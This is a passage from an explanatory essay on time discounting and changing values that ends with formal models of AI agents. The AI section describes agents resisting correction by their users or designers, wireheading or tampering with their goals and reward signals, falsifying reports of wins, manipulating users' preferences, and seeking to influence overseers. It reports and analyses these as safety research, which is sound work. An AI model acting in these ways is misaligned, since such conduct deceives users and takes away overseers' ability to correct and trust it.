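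Suppose a unit of such money is worth one unit of utility. The consistent worker would pay 0.2 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay 5 if she were full and need to be paid 1 otherwise, so on average she would still pay 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. If the average price fell between the two dates, her tastes on the day couldn't explain the fall. Strack and Taubinsky think that a few recent studies of effort plausibly meet this requirement.

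Even the random visits in Malawi don't remove the problem entirely. People visited just before the first payment also had up to two more weeks to learn about their needs than people visited early.

### Reversals from poor foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that would give future utility its full weight if it could see the future clearly. To estimate how good a future event will be, the agent imagines it, but this guess contains random error, which is larger for more distant events. A sensible agent therefore moves its estimate from the guess towards the average for events of that kind, and moves it further when the guess is less reliable.

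If that average is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, the agent's average estimate is the true value multiplied by

1/(1 + α × delay).

Here α is the variance of the error at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the events' true values. This is the hyperbolic curve again. With α = 1, it gives the weights of the 16-or-30 agent in the first section, so this agent, judged by its average estimates, changes its plan in the same way.

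Unlike the earlier agent's Monday self, this agent's Monday self doesn't want to prevent the change, because its Tuesday self will have the same aims and better information. Gabaix and Laibson compare the agent to a driver who sees a pothole ahead and thinks it is small. He realises how large it is only when it's too late to brake, but we wouldn't conclude that he cared less about the bump because it was in the future. They say discounting of this kind has no normative significance, since the agent would stop discounting if it knew the future. Such reversals therefore don't count against any of the three views, and they don't support the view that each moment should use its own weights.

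The theory predicts that people will seem more patient when they have more experience of a choice or more time to think about it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging task with similar timing. The theory probably explains choices about snacks and chores better than it explains Halevy's results. A student who reads "$104 in a week" doesn't have to guess the amount, although she may have to guess how useful it will be.

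### What a wish to commit reveals

Asking whether people want to restrict their own later choices might separate these explanations. Someone who expects to learn useful information would rather stay free to change her mind, while a sophisticated agent with present bias would accept a restriction or even pay for one.

Some people choose to restrict themselves. Halevy cites one study in which 35% of people accepted a pay scheme that held them to a commitment, and another in which 11% of those offered a savings account to help them stop smoking took it up. Augenblick and colleagues found that people with more present bias about effort were more likely to want a binding commitment, which suggests that some of them foresaw that they would change their minds.

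A low demand for commitment is harder to interpret. Giné and colleagues point out that naive people see no need for commitment and that others may reject a badly designed scheme. The economists Breig, Gibson and Shrader studied how people respond to information about their past choices, and rejected the hypothesis that present bias is the only source of inconsistency in people's plans for work. Their results are consistent with optimism, which could also explain why few people want to commit themselves, since someone who expects the work to go well sees no reason to bind herself to it.

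Demand for commitment can also be high for reasons other than distrust of one's later self. A farmer might lock her savings away to keep them from relatives who ask for money, even if she trusts her later self completely. Strack and Taubinsky conclude that adding data on commitment to data on revised choices doesn't solve the problem of inferring time preferences. When they added the commitment choices that Augenblick and colleagues recorded, the range of time preferences that could explain the results hardly narrowed.

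## Whose values should judge an event when values change

Some of the people in these experiments may have changed their plans because they had come to value the options differently. Discount weights alone cannot represent that. The formula for V(τ) has so far used a utility u(x) that is the same whenever the agent evaluates, so we now let utility depend on both dates, as the discount weight does:

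V(τ) = Σ D(τ,t) × u(τ,t,x_t), summing over every event time t from τ onward.

Here u(τ,t,x) is how good outcome x at date t seems to the agent at τ. Only the product of weight and utility affects the agent's choices, so we can call that product the weighted utility, W(τ,t,x).

### The general condition for keeping plans

With finitely many dates, an agent that can face gambles keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when

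W(τ,t,x) = α(τ) × F(t,x) + c(τ,t).

F is a single fixed function of date and outcome, and α(τ) is a positive number for each evaluation time. The last term, c(τ,t), can differ between dates but is the same for every outcome on a given date.

Such an agent keeps its plans for the same reason that an agent with fixed-date weights does. The c terms add the same total to every option, so at each evaluation time the agent ranks its remaining options by the sum of F(t,x_t).

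The proof in the other direction uses gambles. Suppose that on Monday the agent prefers plan A to plan B and plan B to plan C, and that B's value lies 70% of the way from C's to A's. The agent is then indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If B lay 60% of the way on Tuesday, a gamble with a 65% chance of A and otherwise C would look worse than B on Monday but better on Tuesday, and the agent would change its plan. So the relative spacing between plans must stay the same, which means that Tuesday's values are Monday's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If two plans differ only on Friday, the whole difference between their values comes from Friday's outcomes, so the same multiplier must apply to Friday's weighted utilities. The same argument applies to each of the other dates.

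If utility never changes, this condition reduces to Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13. Drouhin's theorem for continuous time similarly requires the part that depends on evaluation time to factor out.

Utility can depend on event time in any way without changing the agent's plans. Dependence on evaluation time usually does change them, as it did for the office workers who chose snacks while hungry. The exception is a change of scale, because someone who comes to care twice as much about everything still makes the same choices.

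### Travel or a garden at sixty

Suppose that at 30 a woman rates travel at 10 and a garden at 4. She knows that at 60 she will rate travel at 3 and a garden at 8. She doesn't discount. At 30 she sets up a fund that will pay for one or the other when she is 60.

If she uses current values, the ones she holds when she evaluates, she compares 10 for travel with 4 for the garden and funds travel. At 60 she compares 3 with 8 and wishes she had funded the garden. If she uses event-time values, the ones she will hold when the event happens, she compares 3 with 8 at both ages and funds the garden.

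| Values she uses | At 30: travel at 60 | At 30: garden at 60 | At 60: travel | At 60: garden | Keeps her plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current values | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 | No |
| Event-time values | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Her values at 30, kept for good | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | Yes |

Under current values, travel's lead over the garden changes from 6 to −5. Multiplying by a positive number can't produce that change, so this row fails the condition. The other two rows meet it but lead to different choices, so she can't use consistency to decide whether to defer to the values she will have at 60.

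If she is choosing between travel and a garden for age 60, she only needs to know which she will rate higher then. To choose between events at different ages, she also needs a common scale for the strength of her preferences at those ages. Suppose she can afford only travel at 30 or a garden at 60. Her event-time values favour travel, by 10 to 8. If we doubled her ratings at 60, to 6 for travel and 16 for the garden, she would make the same choices at 60, but at 30 she would save for the garden. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, assumes that a common scale exists and defends the assumption at length, because some philosophers deny it.

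### New facts, new pleasures and new values

A person can go from wanting to travel to wanting a garden without changing her values. If her doctor tells her at 59 that long flights have become dangerous for her, she will cancel the trip, but at 30 she would have agreed that she should in that case. Only her beliefs about how likely each outcome is have changed, and responding to that change doesn't break her plan.

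Pettigrew treats beliefs and values differently. He compares a person's past, present and future selves to members of a group. When one member decides for the group, the others can't reasonably complain if she uses her own well-informed beliefs, because everyone wants to get the facts right. But they can reasonably complain if she considers only her own values.

She may also foresee that she will enjoy different things. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a friend asks him on Monday which ice cream to deliver on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more early in the week and dark chocolate more on Fridays. He should ask for dark chocolate, because on both days he wants to enjoy what he eats, and only the flavour he enjoys changes. In the formula, utility depends on event time and not on evaluation time, so he has no reason to change his order later.

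Pettigrew's brother joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. He was jokingly ignoring the fact that his tastes would have changed by the time he ate it.

We can tell which kind of change the woman faces by asking what she would want at 30 if she knew how travel and gardening would feel at 60. If she wanted to travel at 60 only because she expected to enjoy it, she would choose the garden, so 10 and 4 were never the right ratings for events at 60. But she may think seeing the world is worthwhile whether or not she enjoys it. Then she would still want to travel at 60, and her values at the two ages conflict.

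### Current values with a fixed discount schedule

Webb models a decision-maker in continuous time to study governments that keep one discount schedule while ministers and their aims change. The minister at time τ applies her current utility to the whole future and doesn't expect her successors to have different tastes. Webb compares her to a policymaker who enjoys power "as if it will last forever".

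The schedule specifies what share of the total weight lies beyond each delay. If R(n) is that share for a delay of n, then R starts at 1 and falls steadily towards 0. An interval from s to t has the weight

R(s − τ) − R(t − τ),

and an outcome that lasts for that interval contributes its current utility multiplied by this weight. R stays the same from one minister to the next, while the utilities may change.

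Suppose a minister can improve life above a baseline during one of two intervals. She values the improvement equally per unit of weight in both, so she chooses the interval with more weight. A successor with different aims may disagree about what counts as an improvement. But if the successor decides equally far in advance, she will choose the corresponding interval for her own improvement.

Webb calls a more general version of this comparison a time tradeoff. It starts with two futures that the agent ranks equally. Both contain the same outcome, but during different intervals. The same better outcome then replaces the original in both futures. If the agent now prefers the first future, the first interval has more weight. Any other differences between the futures cancel out, because she ranked them equally before the change.

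Two conditions describe how these comparisons behave as time passes:

- *Time tradeoff invariance*: if two intervals have equal weight, they still do after the evaluation time and both intervals shift by the same amount.
- *Time tradeoff consistency*: if two intervals have equal weight, they still do when only the evaluation time moves.

They resemble time invariance and time consistency, but they compare intervals rather than the outcomes within them. At each evaluation time, one has to pick outcomes and futures that suit the agent's current tastes.

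Webb proves in Theorem 1 that, given basic axioms, time tradeoff invariance holds exactly when the agent discounts its current utility by a fixed schedule of delays. The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking at each evaluation time, a preference for futures that are better at every moment, and a form of continuity. Theorem 2 adds time tradeoff consistency, and the schedule must then fall at a constant rate.

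One direction of Theorem 2 holds because constant-rate weights split into two factors. With R(n) = δⁿ, the interval's weight is δ^(−τ) × (δ^s − δ^t). The evaluation time τ appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every interval, so it can't change which of two intervals has more weight.

Suppose the woman who will come to prefer gardening uses current values and can pay for an improvement either in her sixties or from age 70 to 90. The table gives each interval's weight under two schedules.

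| R(n), with n in decades | At 30: ages 60–70 | At 30: ages 70–90 | At 60: ages 60–70 | At 60: ages 70–90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1/2)ⁿ, a constant rate | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 1/(1 + n) | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the constant rate, she gives her sixties a third more weight than the following twenty years both at 30 and at 60, so at both ages she wants the improvement in her sixties. But she wants it to be travel when she is 30 and a garden when she is 60. With the other schedule, she also changes her mind about which years to improve.

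Under the general condition, a constant discount rate would keep the plans about outcomes of a person whose values change consistent only if her utility functions at different ages differed only by a scale factor and an added constant. Webb shows that if his agent satisfies full time invariance, a single utility function describes the agent at every date. However, Halevy's students violated time invariance when the stakes were high.

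Webb presents time tradeoff invariance as the principle that justifies keeping a schedule fixed while tastes change. The principle does spell out what a government accepts by keeping its schedule fixed. But given the basic axioms, it is equivalent to that practice, so a minister who sees no reason to keep her predecessor's schedule has no reason to accept the principle either. The constant US rate satisfies the second condition, but the declining UK rates don't.

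### Letting current values decide

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare called the preferences that conflict in these cases "now-for-then" and "then-for-then". A now-for-then preference is one a person has now about what happens later, and a then-for-then preference is one she will have at that later time about what happens then. At 30, the woman has a now-for-then preference for travelling at 60, but at 60 she will have a then-for-then preference for the garden.

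Ideals provide the best case for acting on now-for-then preferences. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, says he wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy. His desire doesn't depend on his still having it later. If he judged his future only by his future values, a dishonest life would seem no worse to him than an honest one, provided he would come to like it as much.

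Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman takes the idea further. In Pettigrew's retelling, the young socialist Pyotr will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. Because he has seen other socialists lose their ideals with age, he signs a document that gives the land away when his father dies and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. She promises not to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. He later becomes conservative and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should keep her promise, which suggests that the older Pyotr has no authority to release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

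Someone who judges future events by their current values can still plan for changes in what they enjoy. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is 90. He would love the trip today but probably won't at 90. If he wants it only for the thrill, keeping his money is better even by his current values.

The main objection is that the later self may hold different values just as sincerely. At 60 the woman gets something she rates at 3 instead of something she rates at 8, because of an outlook she has given up. Pettigrew also worries that people who always follow their current values will become parochial. Following the rule would also lead her to undo her own plan, since at 30 she should secure the travel money and at 60 she should spend it on a garden if she can. The money will go to travel only if she arranges, as Pyotr did, for someone else to refuse her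 later request.

### Letting event-time values decide

Hare named now-for-then preferences but didn't use them to judge an event. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that a person should have an overriding preference now for satisfying her now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. On this view, the woman's wish at 30 to travel at 60 gets no weight because it is a now-for-then preference.

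Hajdin says this requirement can easily look ad hoc. He mentions the possible defence that real now-for-then preferences may be extremely rare, and that most apparent ones are misleading expressions of other preferences. The woman at 30 might say she wants to travel at 60 when she means she expects to enjoy it. Bykvist's wish to stay honest is harder to reinterpret this way.

The best case for event-time values is that each self judges the part of life it has to live through. These values also keep plans consistent, because the utility of an event at 60 is the same whether the person evaluates it at 30 or at 60. Pettigrew calls one version of this view the Unchanging Utility Solution and describes it as "admirably democratic". On this version, a person's deepest value never changes, because she always wants to get what she prefers at the time. The value of a life is then the sum of how good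 each moment is for the self who exists at that moment.

Pettigrew objects that this view leaves out long projects. He imagines Chinara, who is considering writing a novel. While she writes, she will badly want to have written one but won't care about the writing itself. Once she finishes, she will stop caring about having written it. She would never get what she wants at the time she wants it, so the view gives her no reason to start. Pettigrew thinks writing the novel would obviously be rational for her.

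A defender could let each self judge the whole life instead of only its own moment. Chinara would then value the finished book highly on every day she spends writing it. Pettigrew accepts this version, but it departs from then-for-then preferences because earlier selves help to judge later events.

His other objection is that the view makes it too easy to give up one's values. If a path will make a person want whatever it offers, taking it may be the right choice by her event-time values, however much she dislikes the idea now.

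### Choices that change the values themselves

The woman knew at 30 what she would value at 60, and nothing she chose would change it. But a choice often determines which values a person will later hold, so she can't consult those values until she has decided. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives the example of someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

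His later paper represents such cases by a table of ratings. Negative numbers mean that she dislikes a life, zero that she is indifferent to it and positive numbers that she likes it. One of his tables fits the marriage example:

| What she does | Her rating of the married life | Her rating of the single life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marries | −2 | 0 |
| Stays single | 8 | 6 |

Whether she marries or stays single, she will rate the other life higher. Bykvist compares only how she would rate each life while living it. She would rate the married life at −2 and the single life at 6, so on his view the single life is better for her. Her rating of 8 for marriage doesn't count because she would give it only while single.

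Suppose now that if she marries, she will rate the married life at 0 and the single life at −2, and that her ratings if she stays single are unchanged. She will then prefer marriage whether she marries or not. Surprisingly, Bykvist still says that the single life is better for her, because she would like being single if she were single but would be indifferent to being married if she were married. He therefore rejects the principle that one life is better for someone than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led.

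Pettigrew has an example that makes this easier to accept. A café offers two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though you hate the chocolate slightly less, and then you eat the chocolate. After either pill you would prefer the chocolate, but you should clearly choose the menu with the sorbet.

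Bykvist also discusses Dennis McKerlie's suggestion that regret might count separately. A man may be satisfied with his career but deeply regret never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. Bykvist agrees that such regret matters, but thinks it already affects how the man rates his life as a whole, so counting it separately would count it twice. In his published reply, *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, McKerlie (2007) accepts Bykvist's solution in its broadest form.

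Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same within each possible life, which excludes conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. His answer therefore can't settle whether the woman at 30 should defer to herself at 60. His answer also concerns what is good for a person, and Pyotr didn't give away his land for his own good.

A person's later approval of a choice is weaker evidence when the choice produced that approval. In a paper on nudges (ways of steering people's choices without forcing them), Pettigrew discusses a problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed her values.

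### Combining past, present and future values

A third position counts the values of every self, past, present and future. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent person as one who always acts to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Pettigrew turns this into a rule. Each self assigns a utility to each possible history as a whole. The person then takes a weighted average of these utilities and chooses the option whose expected average is highest, given her present beliefs. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation, with the current self as the chief executive who decides on behalf of all the other selves.

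For the woman choosing what to do at 60, the result depends on how much weight her selves at 30 and 60 each get. If they always count equally, travel scores (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 and the garden scores (4 + 8)/2 = 6. If the self who is deciding always gets two-thirds of the weight, the scores depend on her age when she decides.

| Weights | At 30: travel at 60 | At 30: garden at 60 | At 60: travel | At 60: garden | Keeps her plan? |
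| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Two-thirds on the deciding self | 7.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | No |

If a person averages the values she holds at different times using fixed weights, her plans stay consistent because the average is the same whatever her age when she decides. Pettigrew thinks equal weights are the only principled fixed ones, but he rejects them for two reasons. A person may feel alienated from decisions that give as much weight to a barely recognisable self fifty years away as to the self who is deciding. Equal weights also reward people for adapting their values to their surroundings.

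Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values some independence at work, so the conservation job suits her. But studies suggest that police work would change her values until she liked the job even more than she would have liked conservation. He supposes that her past, present and future selves all rate the conservation career at 6, and rate the police career at 2, 2 and 18. If the three selves get equal weight, the police career has the higher average, 7.3 to 6.

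The same numbers could apply to someone who lives under an oppressive government and can either work to change it or learn to approve of it. If all her selves get equal weight, she should learn to approve of it. Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and monstrous in others. One could give no weight to selves with intolerable values, but that wouldn't change the conclusion in milder cases like Aneri's, where people might only accuse her of selling out.

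He therefore lets each self's weight depend on how closely it is connected to the present self. A past self can gain weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self. Sharing memories and beliefs with the present self also adds weight, as does having similar values, at least about the decision's possible outcomes. Aneri should give less weight to her future police self because it values conformity so much more than she does. With the ratings above, she should join the police only if that self gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

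The drawback is that these weights usually favour whichever self is deciding, so they shift as a person ages and can make her reverse her plans. A trader could then exploit her. Pettigrew accepts this because he doesn't think being exploitable makes a person irrational.

Pettigrew's rule also doesn't determine how quickly the weight should fall as values diverge. Aneri should join the police if she gives her future police self a weight of 0.3, but not if she gives it 0.2. Pettigrew says he has probably not identified everything that connects one self to another.

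## How models of artificial agents handle changing goals

If an agent's goal may change while it runs, its designer has to decide in advance which date's goal scores each date's events. In effect, the designer fills in a table like the table of discount weights in the first section, with a date in each cell instead of a weight. A person, by contrast, can put off deciding whether to judge an event by her present or her future values.

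Here are four ways to fill it in for an agent that runs for three dates. Each entry lists, in order, the dates whose goals are used to score the remaining events.

| Evaluation time | Current values | Event-time values | First goal | Last goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Date 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Date 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

With current values, the agent scores an event on date 3 using goal 1 on date 1, goal 2 on date 2 and goal 3 on date 3. By the previous section's condition, the agent will break some plans if these goals differ by more than a change of scale and added constants. Under the other rules, the agent uses the same goal to score the event whenever it evaluates it. Using the same goal isn't enough to make a rule safe, because an artificial agent may be able to change its own goal. If the agent will use goal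 3 to score date 3, it can raise its score by making goal 3 easy to satisfy.

### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that chooses at each step both an action and the goal it will have at the next step. In the model, the agent can adopt any goal at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine would have.

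They compare three versions of this agent. Let h_t be everything that has happened up to time t, u_τ the goal the agent holds at evaluation time τ, and v_t the goal it picks at time t for the next step. The discount factor γ is constant and below 1, and each sum runs over event times t from τ onward.

- The *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of Σ γ^(t−τ) × v_t(h_t). It scores each step by the goal it adopts at that step, so it uses event-time values.
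- The *ignorant* agent maximises the expected value of Σ γ^(t−τ) × u_τ(h_t). It uses current values, and it assumes that it will go on choosing actions by its present policy, whatever happens to its goal.
- The *realistic* agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but it predicts its later actions from the goals it will have by then.

Suppose an agent's goal on Monday assigns a value of 5 to finishing a task and 0 to idling. The agent can keep this goal or adopt one that assigns 10 to every outcome, and it acts on Tuesday. With the new goal it has no reason to do the task, so suppose it idles.

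| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent scores Tuesday by Tuesday's goal, and under the new goal even idling scores 10. The realistic agent scores Tuesday by Monday's goal, under which idling scores 0. It would refuse the new goal even if every outcome scored a million under that goal, because it counts only scores under Monday's goal. The ignorant agent also uses Monday's goal, but it expects to do the task even after switching, so it scores both options the same. If it switches, it ends up with 0 under Monday's goal.

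Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can get more than 1/(1 − γ), the value of scoring 1 at every step forever. The hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by adopting a goal that rates everything at 1 (Theorem 14). The ignorant agent's expected score is the same whatever change it makes to itself, so it may damage itself by accident (Theorem 15).

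If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, it will only turn into agents that act equally well by its original goal (Theorem 16). The proof goes forward one step at a time. Suppose a change would lead the agent to a worse action after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the change would lower its expected score, and an optimal agent would not make it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as halving all its ratings or rewriting its code to run faster.

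In one of the paper's examples, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its goal with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would use the bug and then only need to prevent anyone from restoring the old goal. A realistic program would not use the bug, because it would play worse chess with the new goal. But the theorem doesn't rule out the realistic program tampering with the chessboard software so that it reports false wins. That would change the information the goal receives without changing the goal.

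*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result, that an agent judging by its present goal won't modify that goal or its temporal discount. Its proof assumed that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain, an assumption Theorem 16 doesn't need. The 16-or-30 agent does gain by rewriting its discount curve, but only because its weights move with the evaluation time.

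Theorem 16 requires the agent to be perfectly rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with limited rationality. Small errors could compound over many changes. For example, if each version of an agent accepts a successor that performs 1% worse, after 100 changes the agent performs about 37% as well as it did at the start.

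### An agent that starts with the wrong goal

Keeping the first goal is desirable only if that goal is right. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent on a small grid with rocks, diamonds, a collection area and a user. The user wants diamonds in the collection area, but the agent's first goal mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the goal. The agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

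| Which goal scores the outcome | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| The goal in force at the time of the event | Sets the switches so that both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both |
| The current goal, with later actions predicted from later goals | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| The current goal, with later actions predicted from the current goal | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and collects diamonds once the user has corrected it |
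| The user's real goal, which the agent has to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The goal the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Works out that this goal rewards diamonds, and collects them |

The second and third rows show the realistic and ignorant agents, which resemble the sophisticated and naive agents from the section on planning. But naivety is useful here, because the ignorant agent expects to keep collecting rocks even after a correction and so has no reason to avoid the user.

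Unlike the ignorant agent, the realistic agent protects its goal from change, whether the change is accidental or made by the user. Which agent a designer should prefer depends on whether accidental changes are a greater danger than an agent that resists the user's changes.

An agent that learns the user's real goal can plan for corrections without resisting them. But it may seek information too aggressively, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. It also needs a correct account of how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

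These results assume that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. Miller and Yampolskiy give an example where that isn't true. An agent that is vulnerable to blackmail might gain by visibly adopting a dislike of giving in, because blackmailers would then leave it alone. In that case even a realistic agent has a reason to change its goal.

### When the changing values belong to the user

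Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which date's values an AI system should serve when a person's values change. In their model, the person's cognitive state at each step includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can affect which state comes next.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

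| Bob's state | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of showing conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In this example, Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans for three steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the scores under each objective for doing nothing at every step and for showing conspiracy theories at every step.

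| Objective | Whose values score each step | Do nothing | Always show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Final | Bob's after the last step | 30 | 300 |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had at that step without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that step, but the system must leave the course of his values as it would have been | 30 | Not allowed |
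| Myopic | Bob's present ones, for the next step only | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged | Those of one state the designer selects | 30 if natural, −300 if influenced | −300 if natural, 300 if influenced |
| ParetoUD | All those Bob could come to have | Allowed | Not allowed |

Real-time scoring uses event-time values. The first showing scores −100, but each later one scores 100 because the influenced Bob is now rating it. Over two steps, the showings total 0 and leaving Bob alone scores 20, so the system would leave him alone. Over three steps, the showings total 100, and the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Final scoring is worse because the influenced Bob approves even of the first showing, so the system would manipulate him even if it had only one step.

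Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons generally have this effect under real-time scoring, at least in a simple class of cases where one irreversible change of values is possible. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be otherwise, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal, because the gain recurs at every later step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change.

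Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a high rating immediately but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A myopic system uses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead mostly avoids it.

Real-time scoring favors influencing Bob because he gains 100 a step, which is a good reason only if his ratings in the two different states are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues also consider the reply that the natural Bob should have rated the first showing much lower if it was so bad. If he did, the influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

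ParetoUD takes the opposite approach. It allows a plan only if there is no state in which Bob would rank it below doing nothing. If several plans pass, it picks one for which any alternative that is better by Bob's values in one state is worse by his values in another. The natural Bob ranks any showing below doing nothing, so only doing nothing passes.

Constrained real-time scoring and ParetoUD protect Bob, but they are often too cautious to help. ParetoUD recommends the default action in four of the paper's five small examples. This caution is a drawback in a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use partly because they hope it will change them.

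Carroll and colleagues show why no formula can easily fix this. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at 100 and says she would want it even when tired. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so an objective that depends only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of influencing Bob.

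*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that limits how much a system may change a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. It measures the change as the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under a baseline policy. If the total limit is zero and the baseline is doing nothing, this is close to the constrained objective in the table. A higher limit would let the system teach or encourage people. But the distances alone still can't distinguish Bob from Diana, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. For education, the paper suggests using a human tutor as the baseline.

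Event-time scoring is much less troubling when the system can't affect the values. *BECON* (2026) models agents whose users' preferences and cost limits drift over time. The preferences at each step determine the reward for that step, and the agent must infer them from recent signals. If the agent can't change those preferences, event-time scoring gives it no reason to manipulate anyone.

### Whether current values are the safe choice

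Scoring by the values held at the start gave the better answer both for the agent offered a goal that rates everything at 10 and for Bob. But to modify itself safely, an agent must also foresee how a change would affect its later actions. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function and can still damage itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore overstates the 2016 result by calling self-modification harmless exactly when the agent uses its current utility function.

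An agent that meets both conditions has a reason to resist correction. Suppose its designers discover that the task it rates at 5 is harmful and plan to give it another goal. If it expects to score 5 when left alone and 0 after the correction, it will give up anything worth less than 5 to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that if learning works by changing the goal, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

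A system that scores everything by a person's initial values can preserve a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will influence him to become one again. Relearning his values from time to time may not help, because the system has kept him in a state in which he endorses what it does.

A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial values can still have an incentive to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. A system that scores by this ambition encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him. The system doesn't aim to change his values, but it has to change them to give him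 what he first wanted.

Two papers from 2025 propose ways to remove the resistance to correction without returning to event-time values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal that places no value on its own survival into one that makes the agent accept updates. If, roughly, accepting an update affects only whether the goal survives, the converted agent can perform just as well by the original goal until an update arrives. At least in theory, then, an agent can keep a goal for present decisions without defending it against later correction.

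*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides the goal into five parts, ranked from highest to lowest: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. A gain on a lower part cannot make up for a loss on a higher one, so the 5 from the task couldn't justify preventing a correction. The paper proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a one-round game. It also proves an upper limit on the chance of a safety violation over longer periods when the agent has learned each part imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Theorem 16 does not cover such imperfect agents.

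*The Veto Variable* extends the worry about correction to the people who set and enforce an agent's goal, since the agent may have reason to influence them if they stand in its way. The paper describes this incentive as formally derived, which overstates its source. The diagrams Everitt and colleagues use can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, and they claim only that standard agents *may* have a reason to tamper.

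### Evidence from trained systems

The agents in these theorems have an explicit goal and know how their actions would change it. Trained systems may not fit that description, but some learning algorithms seem closer to one kind of agent than to another. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions, may naturally ignore later changes of goal. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method, may take them into account.

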